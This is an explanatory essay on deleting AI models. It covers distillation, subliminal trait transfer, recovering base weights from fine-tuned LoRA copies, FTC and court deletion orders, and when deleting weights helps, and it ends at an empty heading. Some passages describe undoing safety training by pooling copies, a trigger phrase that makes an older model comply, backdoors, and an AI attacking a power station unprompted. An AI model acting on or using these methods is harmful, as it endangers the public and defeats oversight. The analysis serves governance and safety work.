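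Better defences against distillation may soon provide more evidence of how much Chinese AI development depends on it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early signs that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is central to Chinese development, that cut should slow it. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be a first sign of this, but the new American chip rule took effect a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

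None of these defences affects answers that someone has already saved. If Anthropic deleted every version of Claude tomorrow, MiniMax could still use its 13 million exchanges to train new models, starting from better base models as these appeared. Some conversations are also sold. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying them from third parties as harder to stop than direct collection. A developer that wanted to delete all of its model's answers might not know who had them.

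### Can harmless-looking data pass on a trait?

Old logs may remain unsafe even after a developer removes everything that displays an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's filtered outputs sometimes still acquires the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly downloadable models to find out when this happens.

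The researchers first told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only answers that contained nothing but correctly formatted numbers, until they had 10,000 examples. The student was the same model without the instruction about the animal. They fine-tuned it on the numbers, then asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

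The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the fine-tuning and in up to 50.4% afterwards, even though the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. One explanation is that a model's likelihood of producing certain words is linked to its likelihood of producing certain numbers, so training it to produce the teacher's numbers also changes how likely it is to name a particular animal.

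But the effect is fragile. Each fine-tuning example began with a standard instruction telling the student that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell to 12.9%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and neither did any preference they tested in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The transfer also depended on the fine-tuning method. The researchers used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a limited change to add to them. The rank of the change is the number of separate patterns it can combine. The wolf preference transferred best at rank 32 and faded at higher ranks. When the researchers instead let fine-tuning adjust all the weights, the effect disappeared.

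Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently in OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply to those models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

A developer that deletes an assistant but keeps its base model has roughly the same setup as these experiments, because a new student would start from the same weights as the old teacher. A rival with a different base model can't count on the effect. In either case, answers that openly display a trait are a much better way to copy it than random numbers are, so someone who wanted to bring back a retired model's character would train on its conversations.

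### Calculating the weights from fine-tuned copies

Saved outputs can at best be used to build an equivalent model, but fine-tuned copies can sometimes be used to recover the deleted weights themselves. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed this for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

A model's weights form large tables of numbers called matrices. In the invented example below, three customers each fine-tuned the same tiny model, and the developer then deleted the original.

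| | Original (deleted) | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 5 3 1 | 6 4 3 | 6 5 2 | 9 5 3 |
| Second row | 2 6 4 | 4 8 8 | 3 8 5 | 4 7 5 |
| Third row | 7 1 3 | 8 2 5 | 9 5 5 | 9 2 4 |

All nine numbers have changed in every copy, so comparing the copies one number at a time doesn't reveal the original. But at rank 1, LoRA can only add multiples of a single pattern to the rows. Copy A's customer added 1 1 2 to the first and third rows and twice that to the second. Copy B's customer added multiples of 1 2 1, and copy C's added multiples of 2 1 1.

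Someone who has only the copies can therefore test any guess at the original by subtracting it from each copy and checking whether the three rows of the result are multiples of one pattern. Only the true original passes this test for all three copies. If they guessed 6 for the top-left number instead of 5, for example, the first row of copy A's change would be 0 1 2, which is not a multiple of 1 1 2.

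Two copies would not be enough, because adding the changes from both A and B to the original gives a wrong matrix that still passes the test for A and B. Testing it against copy C rules it out.

Real matrices have thousands of rows and the changes usually combine several patterns, so Horwitz and colleagues improve a guess step by step. They begin with the average of all the copies and subtract it from each one. They estimate what each customer added by keeping only the strongest patterns in each difference, up to the rank of the LoRA change. They subtract these estimates from the copies, take the average again, and repeat until the average stops changing. The method doesn't require training data or running the model. For Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

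Five fine-tuned copies were enough to recover the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the researchers found these on a public website where users share their versions. Mistral 7B needed eight or twelve copies, depending on the type of fine-tuning. A typical weight in the recovered Mistral models was off by less than a hundred-millionth. Rounding might remove this error and give an identical model, unless the copies had lost precision when they were saved.

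The calculation recovers whichever model the copies started from. If Tarn's customers had fine-tuned its finished assistant, they could pool their copies and recover the assistant. If Tarn had published only safety-trained versions of its base model, outsiders might recover the base model without the safety training. Horwitz and colleagues were worried about this second case.

The method needs copies in which the customer has merged the LoRA change into the full weights. Many people store the change as a small separate file, which is useless without the original model. When fine-tuning adjusts all the weights freely, the change doesn't have to follow a few patterns, and Horwitz and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest case. In 2024, they knew of no family of leading models whose developer had used LoRA for safety training.

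Most people who wanted a deleted model back wouldn't need the calculation. A complete copy that a customer has fine-tuned to write legal letters probably still has most of the original's other abilities, and anyone who has it can use it immediately. Recovering the exact weights matters mainly to someone who wants that particular model or wants to undo what the fine-tuning added.

### What the weights reveal about deleted data

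An order can also require the deletion of the training data but leave the model intact. The legal scholar Tiffany Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the lasting imprint that data leaves in a model trained on it. Deleting the data doesn't remove this imprint, and Li argues that privacy law has to address it too.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to replace a lost fine-tuning dataset using only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. They searched public text for passages that would have changed the weights in a similar way, rather than trying to reconstruct the original examples.

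The difference between the two sets of weights gives a direction, from where the model started to where it ended up. The researchers had the fine-tuned model label each public passage, then calculated how training on that passage would move the original weights. They scored the passage by how well the two directions agree:

score(x) = g(x) · (θ_after − θ_before)

Here θ_before and θ_after are the two sets of weights, and g(x) is the direction in which training on passage x would move the model. Choosing the highest-scoring passages worked worse than choosing at random, because the top passages were nearly all alike. The researchers therefore added passages one at a time so that their combined effect would move the model from θ_before toward θ_after.

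The method was tested by selecting 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, training a new copy of GPT-2 on them and measuring its accuracy. The real datasets had 10,000 examples each.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting factual articles into 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling positive film reviews from negative ones | 55% | 64% | 81% |

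The substitute data closed almost two thirds of the gap between random passages and the real dataset for news, but only a third for film reviews. The method also needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, so it would not help someone who had only the finished model. The models were small and the tasks simple, and a pre-training dataset of trillions of tokens would be much harder to approximate.

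If a company had fine-tuned a model on customer records it was not allowed to use, it could delete the records and still assemble a lawful-looking dataset that taught another model much of the same skill. This would not recover the records themselves. However, some might survive word for word in the weights, since Morris and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers got language models to repeat individual training examples.

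Distillation can pass on what a model learned from the stolen medical records to models that never trained on them. Suppose Tarn deleted its assistant and the records but trained a new model on the assistant's old answers about diagnosis. The new model would have learned from the records indirectly, and Tarn would keep part of the unlawful gain. A search of the new model's training data for the stolen files might find nothing.

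### Making a list of descendants

A developer that wants to know what could be used to rebuild a deleted model has to record which model each derived model started from, whether the fine-tuning used LoRA, and whether anyone holds a complete set of weights or only the small added file. It also needs to count the merged copies, because eight copies held by eight customers may together be enough to recover the exact weights, even though no single customer could do so.

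For saved answers, it is useful to record which model wrote them, which skills they demonstrate, and who has them. A few thousand complete records of Tarn's agents breaking into a power station might help someone else do it, but a year of its conversations about recipes and holidays would not. The list should also include test results, because a student's developer would otherwise have nothing to compare it with, and any datasets that the deleted model wrote or graded for training other models.

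Developers will forget some items, and may leave others out deliberately. An inspector who suspects that two sets of weights come from a deleted model can subtract one from the other. If both are LoRA fine-tunes of the same original, the original cancels out and the difference consists of only a few patterns. Horwitz and colleagues used this check to spot a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among copies of version 1.5. The check works even if nobody still has the deleted weights. If the models were fine-tuned more extensively, an inspector could try the method of Chang and colleagues, who used the harmful requests that got past models' safety training to recognise which models were built on the same base model.

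Neither check can detect a student model that was trained on the deleted model's answers but started from a different base model. An inspector would have to look at the student's training data, and the student's developer may be a competitor in another country.

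## What have regulators and courts ordered deleted?

Between 2019 and early 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered companies at least ten times to destroy models or algorithms as well as data. Nearly all of these orders involved data that the company had allegedly collected or kept unlawfully. They define the banned models by the data used to build them, so companies may still retrain on lawful data. Companies have rarely fought such orders, and when the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend surveyed the field in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), no American court had ruled on when the remedy is appropriate.

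### From Cambridge Analytica to Avast

At first, companies that broke data rules could keep what their models had learned from the data. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Chopra objected that the fine did nothing about the extra value the data had given YouTube's prediction algorithm. The same year, the commissioners voted three to two for a settlement with Facebook over face recognition. Chopra pointed out that the settlement let the company keep the technology.

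The FTC first ordered a model deleted in November 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica. The political consultancy had used an app to gather information on more than 50 million Facebook users, and had trained algorithms on the data to target advertisements. Users were told that the app would not collect anything that could identify them, but it did. The FTC gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms, "that originated, in whole or in part," from the data. The company had already closed and did not contest the order, so it probably had little effect on anyone. According to Wilf-Townsend, every later FTC order to delete a model used similar language.

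The order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, became final in May 2021 and was more detailed. The company, now called Paravision, quoted the deadlines in a compliance report it later filed with the FTC. It had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete any face embeddings (strings of numbers that represent a face) it had made without the user's consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with biometric information from the app. It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. It could keep material it needed as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to report this and delete the material afterwards.

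In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Kurbo had collected children's information without properly notifying their parents or getting verifiable consent. WW had to destroy the models it had built with the data, and the data itself unless parents later consented to its use. Consent can make it permissible to keep data that was collected improperly, but there is no comparable remedy for a model that is dangerous because of what it can do.

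More orders followed against other companies. Ring, a home camera maker, had let hundreds of employees and contractors watch customers' videos, some from bedrooms and bathrooms. Edmodo, an education platform, had collected children's data without parental consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition carelessly against suspected shoplifters. Avast, a software company, had sold customers' browsing data after claiming its products would block online tracking. The last orders on Wilf-Townsend's list date from January 2025.

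| Company and year of order | Data to delete | Models to delete | Limit on later use or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook users' information | Yes | Of no practical importance, as the company had closed |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from closed accounts; face embeddings made without consent | Yes | Users' consent needed before training face recognition on their biometric data |
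| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Children's data collected without parental consent | Yes | No use of, or benefit from, the unlawful data |
| Ring (2023) | Recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018 | Yes, unless technically infeasible | None that Wilf-Townsend mentions |
| Edmodo (2023) | Children's data collected without parental consent | Yes | None that Wilf-Townsend mentions |
| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Recordings that the law required Amazon to delete | No | No use of deleted recordings to create or improve models |
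| Rite Aid (2024) | Customers' photos and videos from the face recognition system | Yes | No use of face recognition for five years |
| Avast (2024) | Browsing data | Yes | No sale of browsing data for advertising |

The lawyers Millar and Marshall describe the limit on WW in their account of the order. None of the limits in the table stops a company from training a similar model on data it has a right to use.

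The Alexa order was an exception because, as Wilf-Townsend notes, the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models. Amazon had recorded and transcribed children's voices to make its voice assistant better at understanding children, and had misled parents about deleting the recordings. The order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models, but what the voice recognition system had already learned from them stayed in the weights. Amazon therefore kept the improvement it had gained from the recordings, which is what Chopra had complained about in the YouTube case.

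### An untested power, and signs of retreat

It is uncertain whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. All but one of the FTC orders examined in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) were settlements, and Cambridge Analytica did not contest the other. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its power to seek injunctions to make companies hand over money they had gained unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives this ruling because it takes no money and prevents future use of the model instead of compensating for past use. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed both scholars' work for Jotwell, thinks the ruling may also help explain why the FTC turned to deletion so often afterwards, since its commissioners may have been developing another way to take away unlawful gains.

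The FTC now seems less keen on ordering deletion. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that no option had been ruled out, but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over their handling of users' data. The settlement didn't require them to pay anything or delete any data, only to promise not to misrepresent their practices. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't include deletion either.

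A company that builds a model on unlawful data today has less reason than in 2023 to expect the FTC to order the model deleted. But one commissioner's remarks and two mild settlements don't amount to a formal change of policy, and the older orders remain in force.

### What Everalbum did next

Evidence of how companies recover from these orders is scarce, and the best of it concerns Everalbum. Paravision announced in *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* that it would delete all the photos and videos from its app, which it closed in September 2020. It released a clean replacement model that month. Paravision reported that, in its own tests, this model made up to 36% fewer errors than the version it had most recently sent to the US standards institute NIST for testing, with smaller improvements in some tests.

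According to its compliance report of about May 2022, the company trained its new models on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe. The suppliers' contracts required them to get consent from the people pictured.

The replacement was on the market about eight months before the order became final. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said that it had already deleted the data and algorithms in question. By May 2021, the FTC was demanding the destruction of models that the company no longer needed. The case shows that an order may have little effect on a company that has time to prepare, but it doesn't show how fast a company can rebuild after receiving one.

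The public also has to take much of this on trust. The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, asked for it, but the report is the company's own account. It confirms that the company submitted its sworn statements on time but doesn't describe the deleted models or how anyone could check that no copies remained.

### Orders in other countries

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a model. As Lee recounts the case, KakaoPay, a Korean payment service, and Apple Pay had sent Alipay information on about 40 million KakaoPay users without proper consent. Alipay had used it to build a model that rated how likely each user was to have too little money in their account, and had profited from the model. The regulator also fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay.

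Alipay would find it much harder than Paravision to retrain on lawfully obtained data. A face recognition company can buy pictures of other people's faces, but a model that scores KakaoPay's users needs information about those users, which Alipay can lawfully get only with their consent or on another legal ground. When the unlawful data has no substitute, an order covering the data can also remove the ability the model provided, at least until the company finds a lawful way to collect the data again.

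The European Data Protection Board advises the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, concerns AI models that a developer built by processing personal data unlawfully. Lee reports that the measures it lists for such cases include ordering the developer to erase the training dataset or the model itself, depending on the circumstances. The opinion is guidance and did not order any particular company to delete anything.

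### Requests in court

States and private parties have also asked American courts to order models deleted. Texas sued Meta in 2022 for running face recognition on photos uploaded to Facebook, and asked the court to make the company destroy any neural network it had trained or improved with unlawfully captured biometric data. The case ended in a settlement that did not require Meta to destroy any models.

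The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles and asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets" that incorporate its work. By February 2024, four of the 16 copyright suits over generative AI explicitly included such a request, according to a count that Wilf-Townsend quotes. The Times's case was still under way when his article appeared in 2025, and the court had not ordered OpenAI to destroy a model.

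The newspaper relies on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of "articles by means of which" someone could make unlawful copies. Congress presumably had things like printing plates in mind, but a language model can fit the description if the right prompt makes it reproduce a news story almost word for word. Under the Act, a court "may" order destruction but doesn't have to, so the judge would first consider whether the newspaper has suffered an injury that can't be undone, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what the public interest requires.

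Even if the Times won everything it asked for, OpenAI would still be allowed to train new models without the newspaper's articles. This would take longer because OpenAI would first have to assemble new training sets to replace the destroyed ones.

In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not. The unlawful act still in dispute was keeping the pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy them. The settlement did not require the company to delete or retrain any version of Claude, so the models retain whatever they learned from those books.

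### One bad byte

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in some cases but objects that the FTC's wording makes it wildly disproportionate in others. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the whole model must be deleted if even a tiny part of its training data was unlawful. The rule applies regardless of whether that part made the model more valuable, the developer knew about it, or anyone was harmed.

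He illustrates the problem with Shakespeare, whose works are free for anyone to use but make a handy unit of measurement. The complete works contain 884,647 words, and 100 tokens correspond to about 75 words, which gives roughly 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. Shakespeare's share would then be:

1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.000009%

Without Shakespeare in its training data, GPT-4 might write worse sonnets, but it would program and translate just as well. If the plays, or even a single 500-word blog post, had been used unlawfully, an order to delete models built "in whole or in part" from such data would still cover all of GPT-4.

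This is why Wilf-Townsend dislikes the name "algorithmic disgorgement". In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up only the profit that came from the wrong, and courts have detailed rules for calculating that amount, which model deletion skips. He still thinks the early FTC cases were reasonable, because companies like Cambridge Analytica seem to have built specialised models largely out of the unlawful data. In *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an early version of the argument, he says deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in the New York Times case. The 2025 article is more cautious and allows that deletion might be justified if OpenAI had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data.

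He also worries about lawsuits. If losing one case can destroy a company's main asset, anyone with a claim to a few pages of the training data can demand a large settlement, however small their loss. A public agency might not seek deletion when it would be absurd, but a private plaintiff who stands to gain from the threat has no reason to hold back.

His proposed test begins with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model would go on doing, how deletion would affect its other users, and whether a milder order would work. He compares these hard cases to a building that stands slightly on a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stay and make its owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would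 be expensive and the builder didn't know, but they are less sympathetic to builders who knew.

Kaminski argues that model deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, and that a test that starts by valuing the data could bring that difficulty back. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often be enough, for example to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4.

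The possibility of retraining also changes how disproportionate a deletion order is. Wilf-Townsend treats deletion as the loss of the whole asset, but a developer that has kept its other data, its code and its staff loses much less. Roughly:

cost of deletion ≈ cost of retraining + income lost in the meantime + value that only the unlawful data provided

Suppose Tarn earns $50 million a month from its assistant, and retraining without one stolen blog post would take three months and cost $30 million. An order to delete the assistant at once would cost Tarn about $180 million in lost revenue and retraining. That is an absurd penalty for one blog post, but Tarn would survive it. If the court let Tarn run the old model until the new one was ready, the cost would fall to $30 million. A small company with no money for a second training run might not survive either order.

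### When the model isn't the problem

Lee divides model deletion into two remedies that look alike. Data-based deletion targets a model because someone obtained its training data unlawfully, and resembles taking away a thief's profits. Use-based deletion targets a model because of what it does, and resembles a product recall. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows authorities to order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems that break its rules. Lee argues that deletion often fails as either remedy because regulators apply it to harms that originate elsewhere.

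Her main example is Rite Aid. The company bought face recognition systems from two outside suppliers and used them to alert staff when someone on its list of suspected criminals seemed to enter a shop. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but it put the systems mostly in shops in other areas. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

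The FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete the photos and videos it had collected and any models derived from them. Rite Aid was a pharmacy chain, not a model developer, so it may have had no such models to delete. The order did not cover the suppliers' own model, which had produced the false matches, unless someone had trained it further on Rite Aid's pictures. Even a perfectly accurate system would not have changed which neighbourhoods the company chose or how its staff behaved. The five-year ban on face recognition and the rules for future surveillance systems did far more to address the harm.

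Deletion can also punish the wrong company. If a data supplier breaks the law but assures a developer that it complied, the developer loses its model, while the supplier, which has no model, loses nothing. If hundreds of other businesses have built products on that model, they lose a component of those products too. A large language model that discriminates when it sorts job applications may be harmless in a program that summarises emails, but deletion would stop both uses.

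Lee points out that an order to delete a model assumes the model would not have existed without the unlawful data. That is plausible if the data supplied most of the model's value, even if there was little of it. She cites CoCounsel, a legal assistant based on GPT-4, whose maker fine-tuned it with more than 30,000 legal questions. That is very little data compared with GPT-4's training data, but it probably accounts for much of what lawyers pay for. In other cases, the developer would have trained almost the same model without the unlawful data, and can get there by retraining. Deleting the first model then serves mostly as a fine equal to the cost of repeating the work.

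### The case for a harsh penalty

Supporters of model deletion reply that it is meant to punish companies. Companies collect data to use it, so an order to delete the data after training doesn't take away the benefit they wanted from it. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and two co-authors wrote that the remedy should send a clear message of "Not worth it" to anyone tempted to train AI on illicit data.

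Fines could deter companies too, but it is hard to set them at the right level. A company that expects to get away with some of its violations will compare the fine with its gain and the chance of being caught. To put it off, the fine has to satisfy:

fine ≥ gain ÷ probability of being caught

If unlawful data is worth $2 million to a company and regulators catch one violator in four, a fine has to be at least $8 million to deter the company. Regulators rarely know either number. Wilf-Townsend, who sets out the case for deletion before criticising it, grants that deletion avoids this guesswork when the model's value is a fair measure of the company's gain. Deletion also stops continuing harm that a fine would not. After paying a fine, a company can keep using a model that reveals people's private information or infers things about them that they would rather keep to themselves.

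However, the strength of the deterrent depends on how much it costs to replace the model, which has little to do with how badly the company behaved. A company that exploited millions of people's photos may already have a clean replacement, as Everalbum did, so an order costs it almost nothing. One that overlooked a few files in a huge dataset may have to repeat its most expensive training run, a far larger penalty than the formula would justify. Regulators that want to deter large companies probably also need to impose fines, as the FTC did when it fined WW $1.5 million.

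### Could the model forget instead?

Unlearning would avoid much of this argument if it worked reliably, because the court would order the developer to remove only the influence of the unlawful data. Retraining without that data does this properly, but often means repeating almost the whole training run. Methods that use less compute adjust the finished weights instead.

Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that these methods have serious flaws. He cites tests from 2024 in which they generally failed to stop models from leaking private information in the way the data's owners would expect, and also made the models worse at other things. Researchers have separate techniques, usually called model editing, for removing something more general than a particular text, such as an artist's style that a model has learned from many examples.

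A court could also leave most of the model intact and restrict its output by ordering more fine-tuning, or filters that block certain requests and answers. Both can prevent the most common violations, but a determined user may still get around them, so the judge would have to decide how many failures violate the order. Another option is a compulsory licence, under which the company pays the owner whenever the model produces something too close to a protected work. Someone would then have to decide whether a text that is 80% identical is close enough, and count how often it appears. Judges may find a deletion order easier to supervise than any of these, and Wilf-Townsend accepts this as a legitimate reason to choose deletion sometimes.

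The standard for unlearning also depends on the harm it is meant to remedy. Suppose Tarn's assistant no longer repeats any of the stolen medical records, whatever it is asked. The patients' privacy may be safe, but if the records also made the assistant better at diagnosis, Tarn is still selling that improvement. To find out how much of the improvement remains, a court would need to compare the assistant with one trained without the records, and the only sure way to get one is to train it.

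## When does deleting only the weights still achieve something?

Deleting only the weights works best against people who could not have made the model themselves, such as a customer running it under licence. A leading developer can usually recreate an equivalent model, and may need only an afternoon if it kept a late checkpoint. Deletion also destroys evidence that retraining doesn't restore, so locking the weights away is often better.

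### Stopping the model at once

A model can't answer requests once its weights are gone. If criminals are using Tarn's assistant to break into power stations, destroying every copy of the weights ends that use immediately, though Tarn could end it just as quickly by switching the assistant off.

Deleting the weights makes a shutdown harder to reverse if Tarn changes its mind. An employee could restart the assistant with one command if the weights were still in place, but once they were deleted, Tarn would have to restore a checkpoint or retrain.

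The value of that delay depends on what other people do with it. Suppose the assistant is good at exploiting a flaw in control software that power companies need six weeks to fix. If Tarn still has the checkpoint from ten steps before the end of training, deleting the final weights gains the power companies an afternoon, which is useless. If Tarn has only its data and code, the three months of retraining give them twice the time they need. A temporary deletion can therefore prevent lasting harm if:

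time needed to rebuild > time needed to fix the weakness

The attack instructions the assistant has already written for its users would survive, and criminals could keep using them until the power companies had finished.

### What a thief could still take

A finished model is attractive to thieves because they can use it without training anything. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues argued that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites", such as computing power, processed data and better algorithms. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports their warning that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost.

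Deleting the weights removes this target but leaves the developer's methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier RAND work to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and identified 44 ways a rival could obtain such insights.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model, because an insight can improve one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who had stolen this method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

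A training recipe is of little use to a thief without chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang that stole the weights of a model like DeepSeek-V3 could run it on rented machines. With only the recipe, the gang would need millions of dollars' worth of computing and people who could manage the training run. Deleting the weights would probably stop the gang, unless it sold the recipe to a better-equipped buyer. A government with its own AI companies could easily afford the training run, and might prefer the recipe anyway.

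Weights are also easier to guard than what researchers know, because a developer can restrict the weights to a few servers. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so a company that monitors its network has a chance to stop the transfer. An important insight may fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people constantly move between companies and take secrets with them.

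For a company with good security, deleting the weights removes the asset that was already easiest to protect. A company with poor security gains more from deleting an old model it no longer needs, as long as it also deletes the checkpoints from late in training, which are just as useful to a thief.

Deletion comes too late if someone has already stolen a copy of the weights. It could make things worse, because the thief would have the only working copy, and the developer could no longer test the model to find out what attacks to expect or how to recognise them.

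### Would anyone notice a rebuild?

Retraining a model from its data takes weeks on thousands of chips. Supporters of deletion can therefore argue that once the weights are gone, a developer can only break its promise deliberately and visibly. If Tarn promises never to offer its assistant again and then spends three months retraining it, Tarn could not plausibly claim that an engineer had found a forgotten backup.

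The argument fails if a late checkpoint survives, because one person can load it and leave little trace outside the company. Even a complete retraining could be hard to spot. A run like DeepSeek-V3's would occupy less than 1% of a leading developer's chips, and such developers are always training something, so an inspector would have to recognise the forbidden run among many permitted ones.

Governments have a similar problem when they monitor each other's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as an open question whether someone could detect a training run by monitoring a nearby power grid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China could miss important signs of each other's progress, or mistake normal activity for a threat.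 A regulator looking for a rebuilt model could also miss it, or mistake normal activity for retraining.

The developer's own employees are the most likely witnesses to a rebuild. The MIRI agenda suggests using interviews and an international whistleblower programme to learn about AI projects, and either could expose one. But a rebuild may need only a handful of people, so the company might have to trust only them to keep quiet.

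### People who never had the recipe

The case for weights-only deletion is much stronger when the holder received a finished model. Some customers run models on their own machines, and a developer can't always switch those copies off remotely. Suppose a bank runs Tarn's assistant this way. It has the weights, but not the training text, the reinforcement-learning tasks or any earlier checkpoints. If the bank deletes every copy when its licence ends, it can't retrain the assistant. At best, it can train another model on the assistant's saved answers to do some of the same work.

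Deletion also ends the bank's ability to change the model. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals, while a customer who only sends requests to Tarn's servers has to get around any safeguards Tarn has added. If Tarn learns that customers are misusing their copies, having those copies deleted is worthwhile even if Tarn keeps running the assistant itself.

A small developer may have everything it needs to retrain a deleted model except the money. If it spent most of its money on one training run, losing the weights could put it out of business. But many small companies only fine-tune a model that someone else made, and those that keep their training examples and the original model can often repeat the work in hours or days. So a regulator can't tell from a company's size alone how much a deletion will hurt it.

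Someone who steals a model's weights usually doesn't have the training recipe. If they can't train models, deleting every copy would be very effective, because they would have to steal another model. But a thief won't obey a deletion order, so the police would have to find every copy themselves, and the thief could keep the model by hiding just one.

### When the developer has something better

By the time a regulator acts, the developer may no longer need the model. Leading companies release new models so often that a successor could be on sale before a slow investigation ends. A developer may also have a stronger finished model that it hasn't released, as OpenAI did for months with GPT-4.

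If the successor can break into power stations just as well, deleting Tarn's old assistant doesn't remove the danger, because Tarn doesn't need to retrain anything. To find out whether a deletion would help, the regulator would have to test Tarn's other models, including unreleased ones, for the same ability.

Deleting the older model could still be useful if it is less safe than the new one. Suppose Tarn's new assistant reliably refuses to help with attacks, while the old one complies with any request that begins with a certain phrase. A criminal would choose the old one, even though it is less capable. Tarn would lose little by deleting it, because its customers have moved to the new version.

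### Losing the evidence

Deleting only the weights can still destroy a particular behaviour that someone wants to investigate. Retraining usually brings back a model's abilities, but it doesn't reliably bring back that behaviour.

Suppose Tarn's assistant attacks a power station without anyone telling it to, and investigators want to know why. They have logs of what it did, but they can't tell from the logs alone what it would have done under other conditions. With the weights, they can put the assistant in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time, for example by removing the instruction to finish quickly or telling the assistant that it is in a simulation. They can also examine its internal calculations for signs of a planted backdoor.

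A rebuilt assistant would be a poor substitute for the original in an investigation. Chang and colleagues found that a second model trained with the same recipe has partly different weaknesses. If the new assistant didn't attack the power station, the investigators couldn't tell whether they had misunderstood the cause or had a different model.

The weights may also be important evidence in court. A company accused of causing damage might want to prove that its model could not have done it, and the victims might want to prove that it could have. The FTC's order against Everalbum made a temporary exception for such evidence.

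Deleting the weights of a model that misbehaved also takes away something safety researchers need. To check that a test for hidden misbehaviour works, they have to try it on models known to have misbehaved, because a test tried only on harmless models might miss all misbehaviour. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, but those models may not resemble one that went wrong without such training.

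Keeping a late checkpoint as evidence doesn't solve the problem. A checkpoint from ten steps before the end of training would probably be close enough to the final weights for most experiments, but that closeness would also let Tarn use it to restore the assistant the same afternoon. Any file that preserves the evidence well also preserves the ability to restore the assistant, so the solution has to depend on who can open it.

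### Locking the weights away

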